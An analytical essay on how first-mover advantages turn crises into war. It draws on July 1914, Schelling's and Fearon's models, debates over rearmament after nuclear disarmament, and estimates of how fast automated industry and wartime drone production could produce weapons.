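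### How often fear of attack has started a war

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 listed in a standard database. He counted a war as preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked in the near future. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He thought the attackers had other motives even in these cases.

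Reiter's count of preemptive wars is so small that the classification of 1914 makes a large difference. Van Evera would include it, because he counts a war as preemptive if governments mobilized early to gain a lead and this led to war. Copeland's account would exclude it, leaving two cases. Reiter also counted wars, not crises, so his figure doesn't measure how often fear of a rival's head start made a crisis more dangerous without leading to war. It does suggest that such fear is rarely enough on its own to cause a war, which fits the peaceful end of the 1912–13 crisis.

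### The five governments compared

Fear of losing days mattered most in St Petersburg on 30 July and in Berlin on the following two days, after both governments had accepted a serious risk of war for other reasons. It had almost nothing to do with Austria-Hungary's decision to attack Serbia, or with Germany's promise of support on 5 and 6 July. Germany might have mobilized even if the Tsar had kept to partial mobilization, since Jagow told the Russians on 29 July that mobilizing against Austria-Hungary would force Germany to act. The race to mobilize therefore explains the speed of the last week better than it explains the war. But that speed left Bethmann and Grey about two days to reach a settlement once they had begun looking for one.

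The last column of the table follows Schuker's account of who held power in each capital, with Herwig's for Vienna and Berlin.

| Power | What it feared | What it could have delayed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | Decline as a great power; an offer of mediation before it had acted | The declaration of war on Serbia, by about two weeks; the dispatch of B-Staffel to the south | Franz Joseph, Berchtold and a small circle of ministers and officials |
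| Russia | Another humiliation in the Balkans; a German attack while it was half mobilized | Preparations in the districts facing Germany; general mobilization, at some military risk | Tsar Nicholas, whom Sazonov and the generals persuaded |
| Germany | Russia's growing strength; losing the weeks it needed to beat France | The declaration of war on Russia; the entry into Luxembourg and Belgium, at the cost of surprise at Liège | The Kaiser, with Bethmann, Moltke and Falkenhayn |
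| France | A secret German head start; facing Germany without Russia | General mobilization, which it did put off for a day or two; any longer delay would have let Germany get ahead | The cabinet, with Poincaré |
| Britain | A German victory over France; a split in the cabinet | The mobilization of its army, which it did put off until 4 August | The cabinet, which needed the support of Parliament |

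## How an advantage to the first mover produces war, from armies to rearmament

According to Levy, every great power in July 1914 preferred a negotiated settlement to a world war. Several still hurried to mobilize, which left diplomats little time to find one. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of problem with models that reduce a crisis to two states and a few numbers. The models help show how large a first-mover advantage must be before two governments that want peace attack each other anyway, though they cannot show what the Tsar or Bethmann feared.

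The same reasoning applies to states that have no weapons yet. Thomas Schelling, who did most to develop it, applied it first to armed men and missiles and then to disarmed countries racing to rebuild their arsenals. The writer Jonathan Schell reached nearly the opposite conclusion about such countries. He thought the ability to rearm could keep the peace.

### When striking first becomes the safer choice

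Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other suspects him of being about to. Schelling asked whether two calm, rational people could reason themselves into shooting.

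Round numbers make the problem easier to follow than Schelling's own. Suppose that peace is worth 10 to a state, striking first is worth 4, and being struck while it waits is worth −10. If the state strikes, it gets 4 whatever its rival was planning. If it waits, the result depends on p, the chance that the rival attacks:

value of waiting = 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p

When p is 0.3, waiting and striking are both worth 4. A state that puts the chance of attack above 30 per cent therefore strikes, even though it would much rather have peace and would never attack a rival it trusted.

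Now suppose the state can absorb a first blow better, perhaps because it has dispersed its forces, so that being struck is worth 0 instead of −10. The value of waiting becomes 10 − 10p, and the threshold rises to 60 per cent.

| Chance that the rival attacks | Striking first | Waiting, if being struck is worth −10 | Waiting, if being struck is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 4 | 8 | 9 |
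| 30% | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 60% | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 80% | 4 | −6 | 2 |

In general, the threshold equals the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of being struck. A higher threshold means greater crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking or mobilizing first. Stability depends only partly on the aggressor's strength, because a state with a modest first strike can still be dangerous if it expects to lose everything by waiting.

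### Does fear feed on itself?

In Schelling's version, both sides can also strike at once. Each side values peace at 1, striking a rival that waits at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and being struck while waiting at −0.5. With these values, a side does better to attack if the chance that its rival will attack is above 50 per cent. Each side has a fixed chance of attacking without good reason, whether through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war, and both sides know both chances.

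If that chance is 20 per cent on each side, each player averages 0.64 by holding back and 0.4 by attacking, so both hold back. If one player's chance is 20 per cent and the other's is 80, the steadier player averages −0.14 by holding back and 0.1 by attacking, so it decides to attack. The erratic player can work this out and attacks too. Both end up with 0, although the erratic player would have averaged 0.46 if both had chosen to hold back.

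Schelling had expected each player's fear of the other's fear to raise the danger gradually, but he found no such effect between rational players. If the known chances are below the threshold, each player can see that the other has no need to shoot in self-defence. If either chance is above it, both attack.

A long crisis can push the risk over the threshold. In Schelling's model, the players take turns, and each turn carries a small chance of an unprovoked attack. In the round-number game, a 5 per cent chance per turn adds up to just over 30 per cent over seven of the rival's turns. A player who foresees this will attack at the start. Russia and Austria-Hungary did not attack each other in the winter of 1912–13, though their strengthened armies faced each other for months. They may have thought the danger in any one week was tiny, or that they could survive a first blow.

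Schelling does find conditions under which fear builds up gradually. In one, each man is more likely to shoot if he is frightened, and each can see when the other is frightened. In another, a group decides by vote, and its members need different amounts of evidence before they support an attack, so a majority for war becomes more likely as the danger seems to grow.

Schelling's most detailed example is an imperfect warning system, which can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. For a given budget, a state can make one of these errors rarer only by making the other more common. A state that grows more afraid will generally accept more false alarms. But it may answer a false alarm with a real attack, so its rival is in more danger and has reason to accept more false alarms too. Depending on the numbers, these adjustments either settle down or keep growing. *Keynes Goes Nuclear*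 (Wilson, 2019) traces Schelling's idea of stability to Keynesian economics rather than to the logic of deterrence. Schelling himself calls this process a "multiplier", the economists' word for how one round of spending leads to another.

In 1914 both the German staff and Joffre believed false reports of enemy mobilization. Berlin nevertheless waited for firm confirmation of Russia's general mobilization before it acted. In Schelling's terms, it accepted some risk of responding late to avoid responding to a rumour.

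Schelling shows that a state can gain by making its own attack less effective, which goes against military instinct. Suppose the steadier player's chance of an unprovoked attack is 20 per cent and the other's is 60. The steadier player gets 0.2 from attacking and 0.12 from holding back, so it attacks, the other player anticipates this, and both get 0. If the steadier player could not achieve surprise, it would get nothing from attacking and 0.08 from holding back, so it would hold back and the other player could safely do the same. Schelling compares this to two partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

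### When no bargain is better than fighting

Schelling's players cannot negotiate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states that can negotiate ever fight, when war destroys things they could have shared.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whatever the outcome. War is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to either state, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war.

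A first-mover advantage changes this. Let F be A's chance of winning if A moves first, and S its chance if B does. A will accept a settlement only if it gets at least F minus its own costs. B could also move first, so it will leave A at most S plus B's costs. A peaceful bargain therefore exists only if the gap between the two chances is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war:

F − S < A's costs + B's costs

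In the example, the combined costs are 0.2. Moving first adds a bonus to the mover's chance of winning, and the gap between F and S is twice that bonus.

| Bonus for moving first | A's chance if it moves first / second | Least A will accept | Most B will leave A | Room for a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.48 | None |

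With a bonus of 0.12, each state expects 0.52 from a surprise attack, and the two cannot both have more than half. An even split would leave them better off than a war, because together they would save 0.2. But neither can trust the other to keep to it, since whichever broke the agreement first would get 0.52 instead of 0.5. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can arise even when the two states understand each other perfectly.

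In Schelling's model, each player attacks only when it suspects the other will. When Fearon's condition fails, a state would gain by attacking even a rival it knew to be peaceful.

A smaller bonus of 0.05 leaves the two states half as much room for a bargain as they would have without any first-mover advantage, so misjudging the other side's strength or resolve is more likely to wreck the talks. This may describe 1914 better than the extreme case does, because governments were still discussing possible terms in the last days of July. Lower expected costs of war also reduce the room for a bargain. If each side expected the war to cost it only 0.04, a bonus of 0.05 would rule out any bargain.

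### Where the advantage comes from

Schelling and Fearon take the size of the first-mover advantage as given. Van Evera breaks it down into three factors: how secretly a state can mobilize or prepare an attack, how much moving first changes the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio lets the state conquer or defend. If any one of these is close to zero, a head start gives little advantage.

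The railway figures for 1914 illustrate the second factor. If two equal armies of 34 corps each have railways that carry 660 trains a day, as Germany's western lines did, and a corps needs 140 trains, each army can move nearly five corps a day to the frontier. If one side starts two days earlier and the other does not notice, the early side has about nine more corps in place while both armies are assembling. When the late side has ten corps at the frontier, the early side has 19, a lead of almost two to one. When the late side has 24, the lead is less than three to two. It disappears soon afterwards, when both sides have all 34 corps in place.

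The side that moves first therefore has about nine days to do lasting damage. Van Evera's third factor determines whether it can. A force with twice as many men may gain very little against an entrenched enemy, but it may capture a province if it reaches the stations where the enemy's trains are unloading. The generals of 1914 tended to expect the second result.

Governments usually noticed a rival's measures within a day, which limited the advantage of moving first. A state that detects its rival's preparations six hours after they begin and needs another day to decide on a response starts about a day and a quarter behind. For the hypothetical armies above, that delay amounts to about six corps.

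### What the models leave out

In both models, a state loses nothing politically by moving first. But in 1914 France and Germany each gave up time so that the other side would look like the aggressor. If Britain would help France only as the victim of an attack, France improved its chances by moving second, and its first-mover bonus, in Fearon's terms, could be negative.

The economist Baliga (2023) notes in *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, a set of lecture slides, that fear sometimes leads to escalation and sometimes deters it. In Schelling's game, a player who expects an attack does better to attack too. But if fighting each other is the worst outcome for both sides, as in the game of chicken, a player who expects the other to fight will give way. Until the end of July, many people in Berlin expected Russia to give way like this.

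The models also treat attack as a single decision, whereas the governments of 1914 could choose among preparatory measures, partial mobilization, general mobilization and invasion. They could respond to one step without taking the next. Germany's war plan removed much of this choice by joining general mobilization to invasion.

The round-number game also omits Russia's long-term growth in strength, which German leaders were watching. Changing the value of peace can show the effect of this growth. If a government expects its rival to grow stronger every year, so that peace is worth only 6 to it instead of 10, its threshold for striking falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent. A preventive motive therefore makes a preemptive war more likely.

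Finally, real governments are not single players who know all the payoffs. Bethmann probably did not know about the raid on Liège, and the Tsar and his generals ranked the dangers differently. Nobody can measure what peace or a first strike was worth to any of them. We can use the models to ask which changes make a crisis more dangerous, but not to determine whether July 1914 had passed a threshold.

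### If the great powers had been islands

Schelling (1966) returned to the problem in *Arms and Influence*, with the mobilizations of 1914 as his main example. He largely accepted the account of war by timetable, including the claim that a mobilization, once begun, could not be stopped. He also wrote that Russia had a separate plan for partial mobilization towards its southern front, but the Russian staff had no deployment plan for a war with Austria-Hungary alone.

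His main argument holds despite these mistakes because it concerns geography and weapons. He imagines a hundred miles of rough water between each country and the enemy that worried it most. An invader would have had to load its troops onto ships, which takes days and is hard to hide. The defender could then have attacked them at sea with submarines, and on the beaches with coastal guns and fresh troops arriving by rail. A government in doubt could have waited, since being a few days late would hardly have mattered. Its mobilization would not have threatened anyone, because coastal guns cannot be used to invade another country.

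On the continent, preparing to meet an attack required the same trains and men as preparing to launch one. Schelling therefore wanted states to look for measures that protect without threatening. He gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the American air force dispersed bombers to civilian airfields. This made them harder to destroy on the ground but, if anything, less ready for a coordinated surprise attack.

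Missiles on submarines have a similar advantage. A state that wants 500 missiles to survive an attack needs only about 500 if they are safely hidden at sea. If it keeps them on land and expects to lose half, it needs 1,000, and its enemy has to worry that the state might fire all 1,000 in a first strike.

In a footnote, Schelling admits that even islands would be safe only if their governments understood how safe they were. He cites the historian T. H. Thomas, who described a common hope in Germany in the early 1840s that railways would give the defender a decisive advantage and make a French invasion impossible. But in the 1859 war in Italy, Napoleon III used railways to launch a major offensive faster than the first Napoleon could have. Railways helped both defenders and attackers, and people often guessed wrong about which would benefit more.

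Schelling thought the problem extended beyond 1914 and nuclear weapons. Israel's army consisted mostly of reservists, too many to keep mobilized for long without stopping much of the country's civilian work. If a neighbour prepared to attack, Israel would have to choose whether to mobilize and, if it did, whether to strike or negotiate while its army was still assembled. The book appeared a year before the 1967 war, one of the three that Reiter later counted as preemptive.

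Schelling saw a drawback to perfect stability. If small crises could never get out of hand, governments might start more of them. He pointed out that a canoe can be safer than a rowing boat if it makes the passengers more careful. But he thought there was far more danger of too little stability than of too much.

### Rearmament as a race

Schelling questioned whether disarmament would solve the problem by removing the weapons that would strike first, because disarmed countries would still know how to make them. He raised this in a 1962 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", and returned to it in *Arms and Influence*. He observed that the United States was close to total disarmament in September 1939 by the standards of 1944, since almost none of the munitions its forces went on to use existed yet. This delayed America's part in the Second World War but did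 not prevent it.

In a disarmed world, a country's safety would therefore depend on its rearmament lead time, the time between deciding to rearm and having forces that could change the outcome of a war. Schelling argued that if two rivals had no nuclear weapons, a difference of days or months in their lead times could be decisive. The country that expected to be first to build a few dozen megatons of nuclear weapons would expect to dominate the other.

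Suppose one country needs 40 days to build its first weapons and another needs 60. If both start on the same day, the faster country is the only one armed for 20 days. The slower country can avoid this by secretly starting 20 days early, so the faster country has to treat any suspicious activity as a possible start of weapons production. In July 1914, the Russian staff had the same reason as the slower country to want an early start.

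The corps at the frontier in the earlier example lost their lead as soon as the enemy's last trains arrived. A country with the only nuclear weapons can keep its lead by using them to stop its rival from finishing its own. In a war between armed states, the most urgent targets are the enemy's weapons. If the weapons do not exist, the most urgent targets are the laboratories and factories that could build them, the stocks of nuclear material, and the people who know how. An attacker might not need nuclear weapons to hit these targets, since ordinary explosives, commandos or saboteurs could be enough. Schelling compares nuclear facilities in such a war to the king in chess. A country could win the war just by winning "the rearmament race", without defeating the enemy's defences.

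He adds that such a war might do less damage than one between armed nuclear powers. An attacker whose victim could not retaliate would have time to negotiate before destroying it. If one side's lead were large and obvious, that side might only have to send an ultimatum.

*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), an essay first published in 1960, gives another reason to worry about low levels of armament. Ten hidden missiles add one per cent to an arsenal of a thousand, but give their owner a monopoly if no one else has any. Cheating therefore matters more as arsenals shrink, and an arms race that starts from a low level may be more violent. Schelling thought Americans had reacted calmly to the first Soviet satellite in 1957 because they already had so many weapons that no single advance could upset the balance.

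Schelling (2009) made the argument again in his late eighties, after four former American officials, including Henry Kissinger, called for a world free of nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, he asks what it means for a country to "have" the bomb. Switzerland has almost no standing army, he says, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Similarly, a useful answer about nuclear weapons would be a schedule of how many a country could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. Schelling guessed that India, which had already built some, might need a few weeks or less.

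He also doubted that inspectors could find all the material. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer, and a responsible government would have to assume that others had hidden some. He expected former nuclear powers to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of one another's facilities to attack. In any serious crisis, he thought, the first country to finish a few weapons could use them on its rivals' facilities or demand that its rivals let inspectors in to dismantle those facilities. Those doing any of this would see it as self-defence.

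Van Evera's three factors suggest why Schelling was so pessimistic about nuclear rearmament. Russia could not hide the call-up of millions of reservists for even a day, but a weapons programme needs far fewer people and might stay hidden for much longer. The first weapons would change the ratio of forces because one side would have nuclear weapons and the other would have none. Schelling believed that even a few would be enough to force a surrender.

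### Schell's case for deterrence without weapons

The American journalist Jonathan Schell used the same fact, that nobody can forget how to build nuclear weapons, to argue for disarmament. In *The Abolition* (1984) he proposed that the nuclear powers give up their weapons but keep an agreed ability to make them again. If one country broke the agreement and threatened another, the victim and its allies would rebuild their weapons and could retaliate within weeks. A government that knew this would expect to gain nothing by cheating.

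Schell reasoned that deterrence depends on an aggressor's belief that retaliation will follow, even if not within minutes. If rebuilding took weeks, governments would have time to discover a mistake or reconsider a threat. He also wanted the agreement to allow defences against nuclear attack, which would make a few hidden bombs less useful to a cheater.

The round-number game illustrates his hope. If a country can rearm even after an attack, being struck first is less disastrous, and the value of that outcome might rise from −10 to 0. This alone raises the threshold for striking from 30 to 60 per cent. The attacker would also gain less, because its victim would eventually retaliate. If striking first were worth 1 instead of 4, the threshold would rise to 90 per cent, and hardly any alarm would justify an attack.

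These numbers assume that the ability to rearm survives the attack, and Schelling's main objection is that it might not. The attacker would probably use its first weapons to destroy the victim's factories. In *Arms and Influence* he argues that even well-hidden or deeply buried facilities might not solve the problem, because a country that was only slightly behind could suffer intolerable damage while it tried to catch up. It might surrender even with its factories intact. Under Schell's scheme the victim would have to hold out for weeks before it could respond.

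Inspection can also make a country's facilities easier to attack. The country could protect them by hiding or moving them, but a disarmament agreement depends on inspectors who know where they are, and an attacker could use the inspectors' records to find them. Schelling made this point in 2009 about proposals to remove warheads from their missiles and store them under supervision. He also warned that storing a weapon's parts separately gives an enemy more ways to disable it, since destroying the warhead, the missile or the transport between them would be enough.

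A Hudson Institute paper on deterring "breakout", the sudden rearmament of a country that had disarmed, allows that Schell's kind of deterrence is worth considering as an answer to at least some of the dangers. That seems fair. Such deterrence could discourage a government tempted to cheat in peacetime, with months to think about the consequences. It would be less reliable once two governments had begun to rearm in a crisis and each feared finishing second.

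### How strong is the urge to preempt?

Schelling's prediction also depends on the doubtful assumption that a handful of nuclear weapons could decide a war. Bollfrass (2009) denies this in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply to Schelling for an arms control group. He follows the writer Ward Wilson in arguing that destroying cities does not win wars. Sherman's army burned Atlanta in the American Civil War, but the Confederacy fought on until its armies were surrounded. A few nuclear weapons would be poorly suited to defeating armies in the field. If so, a government that saw its rival start to rearm would have less reason to panic.

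Bollfrass adds that the great powers would have disarmed only after accepting this view of the weapons and settling their worst quarrels. They would also have agreed on a swift conventional response to anyone who broke the treaty. In his view, a government would weigh the disadvantages of rearming before it acted, and it could resist the urge to preempt.

The example of Atlanta is weaker than it looks, because Schelling expected bombs to destroy factories that had not yet produced anything, which is much easier than defeating armies. Good relations when an agreement is signed also may not last. Russia and Austria-Hungary agreed in March 1913 to stand down their armies in Galicia together, and less than a year and a half later they were at war. Bollfrass is more convincing about the urge to preempt. Schelling asserts in 2009 that it "would dominate", but in his own 1960 model rational players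 wait as long as the chance of attack stays below a threshold, and he gives no reason to think the chance would exceed that threshold in every crisis.

Schelling also considered better outcomes. Former nuclear powers might deter one another by announcing that they would promptly match any rearmament, which is close to Schell's idea. If a race had already begun, the two sides might agree to build small arsenals together, using the inspectors already in place to check on each other. He hoped only that this "might, just might" work. Like the agreement of March 1913, such a deal would give neither side a head start, but they would have to negotiate it while their factories were already running.

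Governments could make such an agreement easier by deciding beforehand what each may do if another starts to rearm. Michael O'Hanlon, who is sceptical of abolition but not opposed to it, argued in a paper for Brookings (2012) that any treaty would need clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. Without them, a lawful response to cheating could look much like cheating. The rules would also have to allow for the time it takes to confirm a violation, because a country that waited for proof might finish rearming after the violator did.

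## How fast automated industry could produce weapons

A country's chances in Schelling's rearmament race would depend on how quickly its factories could produce enough weapons to affect the outcome. Factories can already make small drones quickly, since Ukraine produces more than a million drones of all kinds every six weeks. Large warships still take years to build. Automated industry could shorten these times, but the most detailed estimates suggest that it would at first take about a year to double its capacity.

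### The steps in the lead time

During the rearmament lead time, a government and its industry have to complete several steps, though they can overlap some of them.

| Step | What AI and robots could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and orders | Drafting designs, contracts and schedules | Political agreement, money, foreign licences |
| Conversion of factories | Reprogramming machines, working day and night | Making new tooling, adding safe areas for explosives |
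| Materials and components | Finding suppliers and substitutes, running plants with fewer people | Opening mines, refining and chemical processing, replacing imports that a rival cuts off |
| Assembly | Most of the work on small weapons with few parts | Ships and aircraft, whose parts have to go together in order |
| Testing | Simulation, inspection, analysis of failures | Live firing, flight tests, learning how the enemy responds |
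| Delivery to forces | Loading, driving, piloting drones without trained crews | Distance, the capacity of roads, railways and ports |

Speeding up one step of production helps only until another step limits output. In June 2025 Ukraine could have built 8 million drones a year, but the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported that 40 per cent of that capacity lacked funding. Russia's newest long-range drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, need small jet engines. Vadym Skibitskyi of Ukrainian military intelligence told the news agency RBC-Ukraine (2026) in August that Russia got all of these engines from China, at $35,000 to $40,000 each. More robots on the assembly line would not help if China stopped selling them. Skibitskyi also said that Russian drone output had fallen in July while plants retooled for the jet models.

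Testing can also cancel the time saved by fast production if it shows that a design doesn't work. Russia was setting up production of an earlier jet drone, the Geran-3, by February 2025. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000 a Month?* (2026), it cruised too slowly to escape Ukrainian interceptors, and Russia dropped it. No simulation could have settled this in advance, because the result depended on what Ukraine built in response. Russia took about two and a half years to go from its first jet drones to mass production, even though it was at war and already had a drone industry.

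### American munitions, 1939 to 1944

The United States built about 2,100 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, so annual production doubled every eleven months on average. Raymond Goldsmith, an economist at the wartime War Production Board, later estimated the country's total output of combat munitions at constant prices.

| Year | Output (billions of 1944 dollars) | Compared with the year before |
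|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.5 | |
| 1941 | 4.5 | 3 times |
| 1942 | 20 | 4.4 times |
| 1943 | 38 | 1.9 times |
| 1944 | 42 | 1.1 times |

Between 1941 and 1942 output doubled about every five and a half months. Much of this growth came from converting civilian industry. Early in 1942 the government stopped production of civilian cars, which freed the carmakers' plants and workers to make weapons. A country can make this conversion only once, and by 1944, when the armed forces were also cutting some orders, growth had almost stopped.

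New plants took longer. Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber factory near Detroit in the spring of 1941, completed its first bombers there in the autumn of 1942, and did not reach a rate of about one an hour until 1944.

### Drone production in Ukraine and Russia in 2026

President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on 15 July 2026 that Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and would produce 20 million (*The President*, President of Ukraine's office, 2026). In late November, RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported an estimate that the year's output of FPV drones alone was 8 to 9 million. A pilot steers these small "first-person view" drones through an onboard camera. In December 2023, Zelensky had promised a million drones for the following year, Ukrinform reported. Output has since doubled about every seven months if the factories only just met that pledge, and more slowly if they exceeded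 it.

Other figures describe purchases. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that the ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same months of 2025, while deliveries were almost 3.7 times as high. The headline is wrong because a 3.7-fold rise is an increase of 270 per cent, and because the ministry was counting deliveries, not production. A summary on the Ukrainian site h.ua (2026) also limits the 3.7-fold rise to FPV drones.

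Russia's industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, claimed in July 2026 that his country was making millions of drones and had capacity for tens of millions, according to the news site Lenta.ru (2026). He added that output of some products had grown more than twentyfold since early 2022, or about one doubling a year. That same month, a deputy defence minister said drone deliveries were twice the 2025 level, according to Moskva 24's *Поставки беспилотников в ВС РФ увеличились вдвое по сравнению с 2025 годом* (2026) ("Drone deliveries to the Russian armed forces have doubled compared with 2025").

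Larger drones are far scarcer. Skibitskyi put Russia's plan for August at 11,000 strike drones, and *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) cites a Ukrainian intelligence figure of more than 100,000 drones on order for the year. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* (2026) gives estimates of jet drone output of about 3,000 a month in early September and 2,000 a month later. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). For comparison, the office of Ukraine's president has given a production rate of 40 Bohdana self-propelled howitzers a month.

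Moltke allowed about six weeks to defeat France. At the reported rates, factories would produce the following in that time.

| Weapon | Reported rate | Output in six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones of all kinds | 10 million a year | About 1,150,000 |
| Russian strike drones | 11,000 planned for one month | About 15,000 |
| Ukrainian long-range drones | 300 a day | About 12,600 |
| Russian jet drones | 2,000 to 3,000 a month | About 2,800 to 4,100 |
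| Ukrainian howitzers | 40 a month | About 55 |

All these numbers come from governments at war. Ministers have reason to exaggerate their own output, and Ukrainian intelligence has reason to stress the Russian threat when Ukraine is asking for air defences. The figures for Russian strike drones and Ukrainian long-range drones are too close to rank. But the gaps between Ukraine's total for all drones, either country's long-range drones, and howitzers are large enough that an error of a factor of two would not change their order.

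### Running factories and building factories

A running factory can fill a warehouse in weeks, but building more factories is a slower process, and over a few weeks it adds little. Suppose a country's arms plants produce at a rate r, and their capacity doubles every T weeks. After t weeks, total output is:

total output = r × (T ÷ 0.693) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

For a campaign of six weeks, growth makes this much difference:

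| Doubling time of capacity | Output in six weeks, compared with no growth |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% more |
| 6 weeks | 44% more |
| 3 weeks | 2.2 times |
| 1 week | 15 times |

A government that wanted to rearm in six weeks would therefore depend almost entirely on the factories it already had, unless its industry could double in less than about a month. Growth in the years before rearmament matters more, because an industry that has doubled three times has eight times as much capacity to convert. If robots can switch from making cars to making drones by loading new software, conversion could also take much less time than it did in 1942.

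### Forethought's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, ask how fast such an industry could grow. They wrote it for the research organization Forethought and describe it as a rough note, in whose methods and conclusions they are less confident. They expect three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems watch workers through phones or other sensors and advise each of them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a gain of about 2 times from better workers, 3 times from better-run firms and 2 times from office workers who move to manual jobs, or roughly tenfold in all.
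2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace human workers. No single robot copies itself, but together the machines can make every part that new machines need.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build larger structures. Small things can copy themselves faster, as bacteria do.

They expect physical work to be automated after cognitive work because office tasks leave plenty of records for training, vary less, and avoid the difficulties of working in the physical world. Physical growth should also be slower once it starts. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but it would need years to make millions of robots, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

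The evidence as of 2026 fits this order. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Meanwhile, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate the number would double in about eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, but the total rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of them replaced old ones. China has about 2 million of the world's industrial robots and has put robotics at the centre of its plan for 2026–30, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

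The IFR's totals do not show how many of these robots make weapons. Alikhanov described Russian arms plants as fully loaded and working three or four shifts, which suggests that they still depend heavily on people. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot does three times the work of a person because it can work around the clock, but plants with three shifts already run through the night, so Russia already has the longer operating hours that automation would bring.

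### Why the first doubling might take a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first compares the value American manufacturing adds each year, about $2.6 trillion, with the value of its buildings and equipment, about $5.4 trillion. (They print billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. They think better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.

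The second method starts with a robot that costs $100,000. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that did six times as much work would produce $240,000 of value a year, enough to pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks instead of the usual one or two years. With allowances for this and for cheaper engineering, the estimate is again about a year, though elsewhere the note gives "a few years".

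The first method assumes that all manufacturing can be used to expand manufacturing capacity, but a shampoo factory, for example, cannot produce machine tools. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, avoids this problem by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. American military planners once used the same method to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union. Using 2017 tables for 402 industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

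The two estimates are not fully independent. Both use American economic statistics, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their first method.

Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This payback period shows that companies would want to buy such robots, but it is not a doubling time, because it doesn't measure how quickly anyone could build the factories to make them.

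### From a year to a few weeks

Forethought's "days or weeks" refers to a much later time. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as industry makes more of them, and estimate from other industries that their number will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, the path to a doubling time of six and a half weeks would look like this:

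| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Years to get there | Growth in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 8 times |
| 3 | 5.25 | 512 times |
| 5 | 8.75 | About 33,000 times |

In the middle case, industry could double in weeks only after more than five years of explosive growth, by which time the economy would hardly resemble today's.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so no law of physics prevents complex things with brains from copying themselves that fast. But rats eat food that other organisms have made, while an automated economy would also have to copy its mines, smelters and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any kind of equipment that gets cheaper more slowly than robots could slow the growth of the rest.

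A reply on the forum LessWrong to *The industrial explosion* says its estimate is too slow. The reply suggests that a superintelligent AI could breed something like fruit flies in bulk and merge them into large biological robots. Nobody has built anything like this, and a government could not plan its defence around it.

### What could slow the growth

Electricity is the clearest constraint. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. If the economy gave up fossil fuels, its eventual doubling time would be closer to two years than one. A government in a crisis could divert power from households and offices to arms plants, but this would be another one-time gain, like converting the car factories.

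Binder and Forethought both doubt that minerals would stop the growth. Binder argues that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even much costlier ore would hardly matter, and Davidson and Hadshar note that shortages have never capped economic growth. These arguments are stronger for peacetime than for a race between rivals, because past economies grew only a few per cent a year and had decades to find substitutes. A part that accounts for a small share of output can also still be a bottleneck if only one country makes it, as Russia's dependence on Chinese engines shows.

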